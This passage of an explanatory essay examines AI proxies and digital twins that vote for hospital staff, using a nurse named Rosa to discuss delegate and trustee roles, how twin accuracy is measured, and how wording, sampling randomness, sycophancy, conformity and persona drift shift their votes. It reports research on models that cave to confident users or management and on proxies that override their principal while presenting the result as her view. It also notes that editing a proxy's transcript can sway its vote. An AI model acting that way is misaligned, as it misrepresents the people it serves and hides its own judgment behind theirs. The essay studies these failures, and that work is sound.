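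The main limitation, which Fulay and colleagues acknowledge, is that GPT-4o invented the voters, so no one can check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. The models are also several generations old, and current ones may have different defaults or estimate people's interests better. No one seems to have published a direct replication with newer models or real voters. For now, the experiment is a good reason to check trustee proxies for drift, but it doesn't show how large the drift would be in a proxy built today.

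The work of a proxy that is supposed to be a delegate can also reflect the model's opinions. On the Habermolt website, agents are meant to express their users' views. Low and colleagues compared opinions that agents wrote from stored memory with opinions written after an interview on the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 from memory and 0.649 after interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase. Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views, but the pattern is consistent with the model filling gaps in the record with its own opinion.

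A careful delegate would notice such a gap and report it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a person's stated preferences settle a question from cases where they don't. An agent built on such a model may do things its user never authorised and present them as the user's preferences. Users may not notice. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of agents for home energy use, participants endorsed their agents' views as their own even when the two expressed those views in clearly different ways. This is perhaps unsurprising, since many people have no settled views on home energy use. But it means a proxy can exercise a trustee's discretion while everyone involved, including its user, believes it is acting as a delegate.

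### Rosa opposes the rule

Now suppose Rosa has said at a staff meeting that she opposes the triage rule because the risk estimates help her get a doctor to come quickly. The proxy's record includes the remark. But the model predicts that over the next few years the rule would bring her less stress, fewer alerts, and less blame when a patient with a high estimate gets worse, so it concludes that the rule would benefit her.

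A delegate proxy has to vote no, and it may give Rosa's reason. If management offers a compromise in which nurses see only estimates above 30 percent, the proxy may point out that Rosa has expressed no view on this. If its mandate is loose, it may also predict her view, provided it labels this as a prediction. It is not allowed to accept the compromise on the ground that it would be good for her.

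A trustee proxy may accept the compromise or vote for the original rule, but it may not report that Rosa agrees, because she doesn't. An accurate explanation of its vote would be that Rosa opposes the rule but would be better off with it, by the model's estimate. The hospital counts that vote as a yes like any other. If most of the proxies are trustees, 134 yes votes could mean that, by a model's estimate, 134 people would benefit from the rule, although most of them oppose it. That might be a reason to adopt the rule, but it isn't an agreement among the staff.

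The trustee's case is strongest when the person has made a factual mistake. Suppose Rosa opposes the rule only because she thinks it would hide the ranking from nurses until a doctor had approved it, when in fact nurses would see it at once. A delegate would copy her mistake into its vote. If a badly worded email had misled 70 of her colleagues in the same way, their delegates and hers would cast 71 votes that defeat a rule most of those people might have welcomed. The proxy can correct the mistake without having any view about what should matter to Rosa. She wants the sickest patients seen quickly, and she is wrong about how the rule affects this. Burke told his voters that they did not want a flatterer, and a proxy that repeats its principal's mistake back to her serves her badly in a similar way. Fulay and colleagues connect this kind of repetition with sycophancy, a model's tendency to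 agree with whoever is addressing it.

But if Rosa understands the rule and would still rather have the estimates than a quieter screen, a trustee that votes yes replaces her view of what matters with its own. The scores in Fulay and colleagues' experiment don't distinguish these two cases, because a single number for well-being combines a prediction of what will happen with a judgment of how much it matters.

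A more modest trustee could take the facts from the best available evidence and the priorities from Rosa. Fulay and colleagues mention a related but more ambitious idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" (2004), in which an AI system would follow the values people would hold if they were better informed and had more time to think. One difficulty is that facts and priorities are not always easy to separate. Whether Rosa gets "too many" alerts depends on how many there are and how many she is willing to put up with. Another is that the model would decide which of her beliefs are mistaken. If she has made a plain mistake, the hospital could correct it and ask her again, which leaves the decision with her.

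### A trustee nobody chose

Burke claimed his independence openly, to voters who had just elected him and could reject him at the next election. Rosa's proxy has no such history, because management gave it the power to overrule her. Her authorization would also be missing if the proxy acted only as a delegate.

The trustee role is harder to defend without Rosa's agreement, because it takes away her best means of correcting the proxy. She can show that a delegate failed by saying that she opposes the rule it voted for, but this doesn't show that a trustee failed, since a trustee may vote against her wishes. She would have to show that the model has misjudged her interests over several years, using estimates she may never have seen. Management also controls the settings, so a hospital that wanted its rule adopted could choose the α that produced more yes votes. In Maria's case, changing α was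 enough to reverse the vote.

Human trustees in a parliament judge a question differently from one another, so their errors can partly cancel out, but trustee proxies that run on one model are likely to share its default stance. Fulay and colleagues warn that trustee-like systems could concentrate decision-making power in the companies that provide the models.

People might still want a trustee for some purposes, just as they want a doctor who argues with them. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for people's well-being, responds to the charge of paternalism by proposing that users choose the mode they want, see a brief reason for any pushback and be able to override it. The paper concedes that opting in does not remove all paternalism. But a nurse who had chosen a trustee for staff consultations, and could reverse its vote before the count, would have much less reason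 to object than Rosa.

An unchosen trustee is also easier to defend when the person has no relevant view that anyone could follow, as with a newborn baby. Someone has to judge the baby's interests, and the trustee overrules nobody. But Rosa has said no, and the hospital could ask her again when she wakes up.

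## How well models predict a particular person

If the hospital doesn't ask Rosa again, it has to predict what she would say. Management might defend the prediction by reporting that its twins match staff survey answers nine times out of ten. That figure means little unless we also know how often a guess would match, and how often the staff would match their own answers if asked twice. If nine tenths of the staff give the same answer to a question, a program that gives that answer for everyone also matches nine times out of ten, without using information about any of them.

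### Scoring a twin

Researchers usually test a digital twin by withholding some of a person's answers and having the model predict them. On a yes/no question, accuracy is the share of answers the twin gets right. On a rating scale, a near miss is better than a wild one, so Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, score each answer as

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

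If Rosa rates the usefulness of the risk estimates at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and her twin's rating is 5, the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83 percent.

This formula gives a lot of credit for guessing. If equal numbers of staff choose each rating from 1 to 7, a program that picks ratings at random scores 62 percent on average, and a program that answers 4 for everyone scores 71 percent. If the staff are split equally among 3, 4 and 5, answering 4 for everyone scores 89 percent.

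Perfect accuracy isn't a fair target, because people sometimes answer the same question differently some weeks later. *Test-retest consistency* is how often a person gives the same answer both times. Many researchers divide a twin's accuracy by this figure to get a normalized accuracy, which is 100 percent when the twin predicts a person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do.

The best-known result in the field comes from the first version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which built AI twins of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, the twins were 85 percent as accurate at predicting participants' survey answers as the participants were at repeating them, so the share of identical answers was below 85 percent. Scientific American's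 *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality* incorrectly described the two sets of survey results as "85 percent identical".

Dividing accuracy by consistency also doesn't remove the credit for guessing. In the data that Toubia and colleagues collected, people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.72 percent and random guessing scored 59.17 percent, so random guessing has a normalized accuracy of 72 percent.

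Twins with the same accuracy can also differ in how well they tell people apart. Suppose Rosa rates the estimates at 6 and her colleague Tom rates them at 4. If both twins answer 5, each misses by one point. If richer data changes the answers to 5 and 3, each still misses by one point, but Rosa's twin now correctly rates the estimates higher than Tom's does. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use a similar example to explain why they also report a correlation across people. The correlation is 1 when the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with their principals' answers, and 0 when there is no such relationship. If the people and the twins both split evenly on a yes/no question, a correlation of r means that twins match their principals in (1 + r)/2 of cases, which is 60 percent for a correlation of 0.2 and 80 percent for 0.6.

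Some studies report a correlation across questions for one person, rather than across people, and this is usually much higher. Nearly every nurse agrees that patients deserve kindness, and hardly any want longer night shifts, so a twin that gives a typical nurse's answers would correlate well with Rosa across questions like these even if it had no information about her. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both correlations for several recent models. The correlations were medium to large across questions, but most were below 0.30 across people, and on about half of the tasks the correlations across people were no better than random guessing could produce.

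### What each kind of data adds

Park and colleagues have since revised their study with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model from Anthropic, and it is now the most informative comparison of the kinds of information one can give a twin. An AI voice interviewer asked the participants about their lives and their opinions on social issues. The participants also answered questionnaires and played games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later.

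The researchers then had models predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American public opinion since 1972. They left out questions that overlapped closely with the interview or with one another. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly.

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap each method closes between giving everyone the sample's most common answer (59.3 percent) and matching people's own consistency (79.5 percent).

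| Method | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Prompt with a short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Prompt with demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Prompt with other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Prompt with the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Prompt with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with demographics | 62.2% | 14% |
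| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A frontier model given a person's age, gender, race and politics did barely better than a program that gives everyone the same answer. Survey answers and interviews each closed half of the gap, and together they closed two thirds, so they contributed partly different information. Interviews were better for predicting people's backgrounds, work and religion, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes.

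The model was nearly as accurate with much less than the full interview. Deleting a random 80 percent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7 percent. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and provide a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

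Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Here the researchers trained a smaller open model on other participants' answers to the same questions. This gave the highest accuracy, but mostly because the model also had the interviews and survey answers. Fine-tuning would be awkward for the hospital, which would have to ask many of its staff about the triage rule to train a model to predict what the rest think of it.

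These results are good evidence for optimism about digital twins. The best prompt gets within seven points of people's own consistency, and the fine-tuned model gets within about four. More data about a person also made the predictions more specific to that person. Park and colleagues checked how often their twins agreed with a model that had no information about the person. Twins with only demographics agreed with this generic model 75 percent of the time and with their own principals 61 percent of the time. Twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic model 64 percent of the time and with their principals 73 percent of the time. On questionnaires measuring the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, the correlation between twins and people rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with interviews and surveys, against 0.95 for people's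 own repeat answers.

The results for games were less encouraging. In one, a player decides how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given demographics missed people's choices by an average of 0.27, and twins given interviews and surveys missed by 0.29. Guessing the average choice for every person missed by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The researchers suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they behave when something is at stake. Rosa's vote would depend on how many distractions she would put up with to keep the risk estimates, and it isn't obvious whether that is more like a survey question or a game.

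### When the questions are new

Peng and colleagues tested twins under harder conditions. They started from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which has 500-odd answers per person on demographics, personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and classic experiments. Toubia and colleagues had already built twins from this dataset that predicted people's answers in these experiments and a pricing study with 71.72 percent accuracy. That is 88 percent of test-retest accuracy, but random guessing reaches 72 percent of it. Toubia's team tried a dozen or so ways of building the twins, including fine-tuning on 500 training samples, and all had an accuracy between about 68 and 72 percent.

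But Toubia and colleagues hadn't compared these twins with simpler ones, so Peng and colleagues invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news online. They preregistered 164 outcomes and had the twins answer the same questions as the people. Each full twin was GPT-4.1 with all of one participant's earlier answers in its prompt. They compared it with a twin given only 14 demographic facts about the participant and with GPT-4.1 given no information about them.

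The third column below shows each method's improvement over random guessing as a share of the improvement that perfect accuracy would give. For the full twins, this is (0.748 − 0.629) / (1 − 0.629) = 0.119 / 0.371, or about 32 percent.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Share of the room filled | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 32% | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 31.5% | 0.145 |
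| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 28% | 0.080 |
| Random guessing, no model | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |

Full twins, which had over 500 answers from each person, achieved half a percentage point more of the possible improvement in accuracy than demographic twins, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Perfect accuracy is an unreasonable target because people don't always answer consistently. If their consistency on the new questions was about 0.82, as in the original dataset, full twins achieved about 62 percent of the realistic improvement and demographic twins about 61 percent, so the comparison hardly changes.

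The correlation did improve, from 0.145 to 0.197, so full twins were somewhat better at ranking people. But it is still low, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in people's answers, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but none beat the best version built on GPT-4.1, which reached 0.232.

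Some of the errors in these studies would matter to a hospital. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine that had a 5 percent chance of killing them, to protect against a flu that would kill 10 percent of those who caught it. About 45 percent of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of their twins. In another experiment, people judged a doctor's decision to operate more harshly when the operation failed, while the twins approved of it regardless of the outcome. The researchers think twins may systematically trust the medical profession more than people do. If so, twins voting for nurses on what doctors may keep to themselves could lean towards yes for reasons unrelated to the nurses.

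### Why the results differ

Adding rich data to demographics raised accuracy by 12 points for Park and colleagues but by only 0.2 points for Peng and colleagues. Scoring explains part of the gap, because an exact-match score gives no credit for guesses near the middle of a scale. However, Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results than Peng and colleagues with nearly the same scoring. They used three open models to build twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel and predict their answers to 183 withheld questions. On average, using the full record instead of only demographics raised accuracy by 5.2 points and the correlation across people by 0.219. The highest accuracy was 78.8 percent, and the highest correlation, from a different model, was 0.590.

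The questions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Kinzinger and Hartmann withheld a random fifth of the questions in one big survey, so the record usually still contained answers on the same topics. Most of the questions were about topics like work, housing, income and migration, and fewer than 4 percent were about attitudes, values and personality. If a record describes someone's job and household in detail, a missing fact about either is often easy to infer. Peng and colleagues asked new questions, and much of what they asked about had no close counterpart in the record.

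Twins may also do better on famous experiments, because models have probably seen descriptions of them in their training text. In the new studies, twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The default effect is people's tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected. A test that relies on famous experiments can therefore make a twin look better than it is.

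Two other studies from 2026 support the idea that relevance counts for more than volume. When Zhang and Ma had digital twins complete personality questionnaires, a selection of the most relevant information about each person worked nearly as well as the full record. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, used ratings by 301 young smokers of messages meant to help them quit. Each person had rated ten messages on a five-point scale. A twin saw seven of these ratings and a profile of the person, and predicted the other three. The best twins got 45 to 49 percent exactly right, depending on what the smokers were rating, which was about 12 percentage points better on average than models without the person's own ratings. That is a useful gain from only seven examples, though the twins were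 still wrong about half the time.

The two staff surveys would therefore help a great deal in predicting Rosa's views if they had asked who should see which patient information. If they asked about the canteen and the rota, even hundreds of answers might improve the prediction very little. The hospital can't learn which is the case from the accuracy of someone else's digital twins.

### Unusual people

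Twins also tend to be too similar to one another. In 154 of the 164 outcomes in the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer was on average 0.252 from its principal's, but only 0.175 from that of the model with no information and 0.132 from the demographic twin's. The personal data moved the twins away from the model's default, but not far enough to match their principals.

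Digital twins are better suited to people with ordinary views. Zhang and Ma found that twins' answers tended to be too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high answers. Including relevant data about the person in the prompt weakened this tendency but did not eliminate it.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) examined whether a low average error shows that a model has captured the individual. They gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as those people. They compared the results with those of the same models given no posts, and with random answers generated to match how people in general score. Neither providing posts nor using longer extracts consistently improved the predictions. The models did better for people near the middle of a trait than for people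 at the extremes, where they often stuck to central values or did well at one end and badly at the other.

The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and Facebook posts are a poorer source than a two-hour interview. Part of the difficulty was also inferring personality from the posts. Given a person's personality scores directly, GPT-4 was the best of the models at producing matching answers. But the study still shows why a low average error can be misleading. Most people are near the middle of most traits, so a twin that always answers as a moderate person would can have a low average error while failing for the few people who differ most from everybody else. Those people would be harmed most by a proxy that makes them sound typical.

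### Getting the total right

A crowd of proxies can come close to the right total because individual mistakes cancel out, as with the AI voters in Aarau. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested predictions of both individual choices and totals in Brazil. In 2022, a group of 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from a set of 67 in the programmes of the two main presidential candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on the demographics and choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the choices of the other half from their demographics.

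The best model predicted 76.68 percent of choices correctly, where random guessing would get 50 percent. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than assuming that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where knowing which side someone is on doesn't help, so they had learned more than party lines. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

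Estimates of the group's overall preferences improved much more. The researchers calculated how often each policy won its comparisons among all 267 volunteers, then tested how well a smaller sample could reproduce these results. Results from a random 5 percent of volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in the full results. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised the figure to roughly 75 percent, though this is little evidence of how well the model predicted any one of them.

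*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts how groups of Europeans divide on survey questions, without needing interviews or individual training records. On questions withheld from training, its predictions were off by about 4.5 percentage points, measured as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to make the predicted and real results match. Using the national result instead was off by about 5.6 points. The simulation may be very useful to a pollster, but it can't predict Rosa's answer because it doesn't represent individuals.

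A model can also match a group's average behaviour without matching how its individual members behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), AI agents repeated an experiment in which people in a network decided each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours or take advantage of them. With the model that came closest to the human results, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. But the agents varied less than the people did, less than half as much in one version of the network, and they responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. The agents weren't twins of the original players, so the experiment doesn't show how well twins would do.

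Suppose 120 of the hospital's 200 staff would vote yes and 80, including Rosa, would vote no. The rule needs 134 votes, so it should fail. If a program hands out 120 yes votes and 80 no votes at random, the total is right and the rule fails. But on average, 48 of the people who would have voted no get a yes, and 48 who would have voted yes get a no, so only 104 of the 200 proxies, or 52 percent, match their principals. A program that votes yes for everyone matches 120 people, or 60 percent. It is more accurate about individuals, but it passes a rule that the staff would have rejected.

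Twins that run on one model can also share errors, as they did with the vaccine. These errors don't cancel out in a vote the way people's inconsistencies tend to, so twins can distort the result more than those inconsistencies do, even if each twin is nearly as accurate as the person's own repeat answers.

If management wanted only to estimate how the staff would vote, group-level accuracy would be enough, provided that it had checked for shared errors of this kind. Claiming that each proxy casts a particular person's vote requires evidence about individuals. That evidence would compare the twins' accuracy on questions like this one with the accuracy of a program that gives everyone the most common answer, and of twins that have only demographics. Even this comparison can mislead the people it matters to most, because the program that votes yes for everyone matches 60 percent of the staff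 overall but none of the 80 who oppose the rule. Rosa is one of the 80, so she should ask how often the twins are right about people who would vote no.

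## How simulated views shift with wording and pressure

Suppose Rosa's proxy votes no, as she would have. The computer crashes before anyone saves the results, so a clerk runs the program again with the same records and draft rule, and this time the proxy votes yes. Rosa was asleep during both votes, so the change can't have come from her.

The vote changed by chance, because the program picks the model's words partly at random. But it could also have changed if the clerk had worded the question differently, or if a manager had first argued for the rule to the proxy. Chance, wording and pressure affect the count in different ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

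### Asking the same question twice

A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At a temperature of zero, the program should always take the most probable option, which makes a vote easier to repeat but can distort the count. If the model gave each of the 200 proxies a 55 percent chance of voting yes, random draws would produce about 110 yes votes, while a temperature of zero would produce 200.

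Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave six models profiles of imaginary Koreans and asked each model to choose between two positions on questions such as how to enforce environmental rules. When they asked again, with no discussion in between, 16 percent of the answers changed, ranging from 5 to 30 percent across the models. Some of these changes may be due to the order of the two positions, which was random.

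To see what this would do to the hospital's vote, suppose the first run happened to match all 200 people. Let s be the share who support the rule, and let e be the chance that a proxy's answer flips in the second run. The average recorded support is then

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

In the hospital, 120 of the 200 staff support the rule, so s is 0.6. If e is 0.15, then on average 18 of the 120 yes votes become noes and 12 of the 80 noes become yeses. The rule ends up with 114 votes, or 57 percent. Random flips move a result towards half because the larger side loses more votes than it gains.

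The rule needs 134 votes, so it still fails, as it should. The chance that random flips alone would pass it is less than one in 10,000. But random flips may also defeat a rule that has enough real support. If 140 people supported the rule, its average count would be 128, and it would need about 149 real supporters to average 134. When a two-thirds majority is required, random flips therefore favour the hospital's existing practice. In this case that helps Rosa, who opposes the rule, although there is still a 15 percent chance that her own vote is recorded as yes.

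### The form of the question

Wording is more dangerous than random variation because it can shift many proxies' answers in the same direction. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text, without changing the content of the questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 between countries, and these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Someone reading the results could mistake an effect of layout for a cultural difference.

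In another test, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. When it had to favour one side, it seemed to value some nationalities above others. When it could also choose a neutral option, it did so in every comparison.

The hospital's ballot allows only yes or no, so every proxy has to vote, even though some staff records may contain nothing about who should see patient information. If 80 of the proxies without that information could choose a third option, "the record doesn't show what this person thinks," and did so, the rule could not reach 134 votes even if all the others voted yes.

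Khan and colleagues mostly studied the answers models give as themselves or for a whole country. A proxy for one person depends on a persona prompt, whose wording also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common types of prompt. A prompt may begin "You are a..." or "Think of a...", or present an interview, and it may state someone's ethnicity or only hint at it with a surname. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared three wordings with the same demographic information, including "Imagine you are a person" and "You have been recruited". It scored how closely the simulated participants' behavior matched that of real ones, and the score differed by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points between wordings, depending on the model and the study. Changing the whole design of the simulated participants moved the score by 3.2 to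 24.4 points, so rephrasing had a smaller effect, but not always a negligible one.

Careful prompts can reduce the problem. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the researchers told a model to write persona descriptions that guard against the stereotyped conclusions another model might draw from them. Two wordings of this instruction gave results that did not differ significantly. The problem may also be concentrated in a few questions and groups. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) examined more than 70,000 simulated answers from two open models. Adding a persona barely changed the answers to most questions, but it badly distorted the answers to a few questions and those for some underrepresented groups. The hospital could not tell from an average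 over many questions whether the triage question is one of those badly distorted.

### Agreeing with whoever is talking

Sycophancy became a standard subject of research after Sharma and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* in 2023. They tested five models and described how these tended to match a user's beliefs instead of answering truthfully. Models have since improved, but very unevenly.

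Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven recent models 240 very short moral stories and asked whether the narrator had done something wrong. After a model answered, a user said "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident" that the opposite verdict was right, and asked for a final answer. They also replayed each conversation without the remark, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

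The remark made GPT-5 mini switch sides more often by 38 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points, but it had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 5. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra abandoned its usual answer in two of 24,000 replays. So language models are not inevitably sycophantic, and a hospital could choose one that rarely gives way.

It would have to test that model on the kind of remark its proxies will meet. When the user said "I don't think your answer is right" without giving a verdict, GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 5 hardly moved, but Claude Haiku 4.5 switched about 22 points more often. The models' rankings under the two kinds of remark were almost unrelated.

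The effects were also about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers were already divided than on stories it always answered the same way. A proxy's answers may well be divided too when its principal's record contains little about the question. If so, the proxies with the least information about their principals would be the easiest to sway.

### Two parties who can sway a proxy

A proxy in a negotiation can give way to the person it represents or to someone on the other side who wants a rule adopted.

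A proxy is supposed to follow its principal, but the principal can mislead it, because people describe themselves flatteringly, especially to their employers. Suppose Rosa told her appraiser that she adapts well to change, but she has argued against every new procedure since she arrived. A proxy that takes her at her word will treat accepting the triage rule as in character for her.

In Yang, Dailisan and colleagues' *LLM Voting* (2024), students in Zurich said which district and which kinds of project mattered to them, then voted on how to spend a city budget. They gave only about half of their votes to projects that fitted those statements. When GPT-4 was given personas built from the same statements, it followed them more closely than the students had. The personas still brought its votes closer to the students' votes overall. But people also vote for things they didn't mention when describing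 themselves, such as a playground for other people's children.

This differs from ordinary sycophancy because the students weren't in the conversation, so the model wasn't agreeing with them. When the principal talks to her proxy, both problems can occur at once. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures how far a model goes along with a user's self-image, including whether it uncritically adopts the user's account of a situation. A nurse who asks her proxy whether she is being reasonable may therefore learn little from the answer.

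The party proposing the rule is a more obvious danger. Suppose management adds a sentence to the top of every ballot to explain that it has considered the matter carefully and is confident that the rule is right. This closely resembles the remark in Huang and Zhang's experiment. Proxies for the 120 supporters have no reason to change their votes, but some of the 80 opponents' proxies may. If a share c of them give way, recorded support is

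s + (1 − s)c

If one in five of the opponents' proxies gives way, c is 0.2 and 16 of the 80 no votes become yes votes. The yes count rises from 120 to 136, and the rule passes although no person has changed their mind. Only 14 proxies, or 17.5 percent of the opponents' proxies, needed to give way for the rule to pass.

If proxies gave way as often as GPT-5 mini did on the moral stories, the count would be about 150. At Sonnet 5's rate it would be about 140, and at Opus 5's rate it would stay at 120. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the models in that experiment gave their own judgments rather than voting for someone else. They do show that the choice of model alone could decide the vote.

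The sentence from management can shift a model's simulated views without sounding like persuasion. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared several kinds of pressure on five models that process both images and text. Plain statements swayed the models' reasoning more than appeals to authority or to other people's opinions did. Under repeated pressure, plain statements led to sycophantic answers 51.7 percent of the time.

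### When proxies discuss the rule

The hospital could let the proxies debate the rule, so that opponents' proxies can answer management's arguments, but simulated discussion can produce more agreement than real discussion would. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recorded 2,788 people in the United States discussing contested topics in groups of four, and built a digital twin of each participant from their demographics, first post, initial opinion and reasons for it. Without further training, the twins' opinions ended up much closer together than the people's did. Training smaller models on the real conversations reduced the excess agreement but left other differences between the twins and the people.

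Proxies can move further apart when they talk, as Flechtner's agents did. A change of mind during a debate also doesn't show that one agent persuaded another. In Jang and colleagues' simulated debates, between 35 and 50 percent of the agents changed sides over three rounds. When the researchers reran the same agents without showing them one another's remarks, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as before in five of the six models.

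Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of people surveyed in 2017, before a South Korean panel on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Over the panel's three days of deliberation, support for finishing them went from 59.3 to 59.2 percent of those who took a side. The simulated debates moved the agents' support by up to 18 percentage points, and in all six models most agents ended up against finishing the reactors.

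The agents gave less weight to an argument when the researchers attributed it to another participant than when they gave no source. But when the same argument appeared as the agent's own earlier remark, 81 to 93 percent of the agents who had disagreed with it switched sides. If twins behave the same way, someone who can edit a proxy's transcript may have more influence over its vote than someone who argues with it.

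Instructions can also produce agreement. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), four out of five agents had a private objection to a policy and were prompted to share their thoughts "while fitting in". About 55 to 65 percent of them conformed, in groups of 10 to 40 agents. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is now old, and the prompt came close to instructing the agents to conform. But a hospital that told its proxies to be constructive might encourage conformity in a similar way without realizing it.

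In longer conversations, a model may also gradually depart from the role its prompt gave it, a problem called persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier findings of drift within as few as eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the opening instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. By the end of a long meeting, the model would be working from a few paragraphs about Rosa and pages of remarks by other proxies.

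Drift varies with the model and the type of conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 recent models with long records of programming work and found that some drifted from their usual manner almost immediately, while one barely changed. A short reminder brought all of them back towards their usual manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that conversations about therapy or philosophy caused much more drift than coding or writing did. Both studies concern a model's usual character as an assistant, so they are only indirect evidence about a model playing Rosa.

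Reminders seem to work for opinions too. When Jang and colleagues restated each agent's starting position in one line, far fewer agents changed sides. But a proxy that keeps rereading Rosa's original view may not respond to a good argument that might have persuaded her.

### People are inconsistent too

Management could reply that the staff are no more consistent. People don't always repeat their own answers, can be swayed by how a question is framed, and sometimes agree with a confident manager to get out of a meeting. It would be unfair to hold Rosa's proxy to a higher standard of consistency than Rosa herself.

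Inconsistency alone is not a good reason to reject proxies, because people are inconsistent too. The gap between people and models may be fairly small. In the Zurich experiment, Yang and colleagues compared the project rankings produced by four kinds of ballot, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.81 for people, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2, an open model that is now several generations old. Reversing the order of the project list completely changed LLaMA-2's ranking. They did not run a matching test on the human voters, so that result can't show whether the models were more sensitive to list order than people.

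Even if people and proxies changed their answers equally often, the changes would not be equally important. If Rosa answers a badly worded question, the answer is still hers, and she can notice the wording, ask what it means or complain about it afterwards. If her proxy's answer changes because the options appear in a different order, that doesn't reflect any change in Rosa.

Asking whether the person would accept the cause of a proxy's changed answer as a reason is a better test than counting how often the answer changes. Rosa could accept a switch to yes because a new draft lets night nurses see the risk estimates, but not because the yes box came first. A manager's confidence is a harder case. Rosa may trust this manager's judgment, and then his confidence is a reason for her. But the proxy's deference isn't evidence of her trust if the model would have deferred to anybody.

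By this test, a proxy that never changes its answer isn't ideal either. *FIGS* (2026) distinguishes holding firm against empty pressure from refusing to change when given a valid reason, and criticizes an earlier benchmark for counting both as success. Huang and Zhang found that the distinction matters in arithmetic problems, where some changes of answer are corrections. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing new working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

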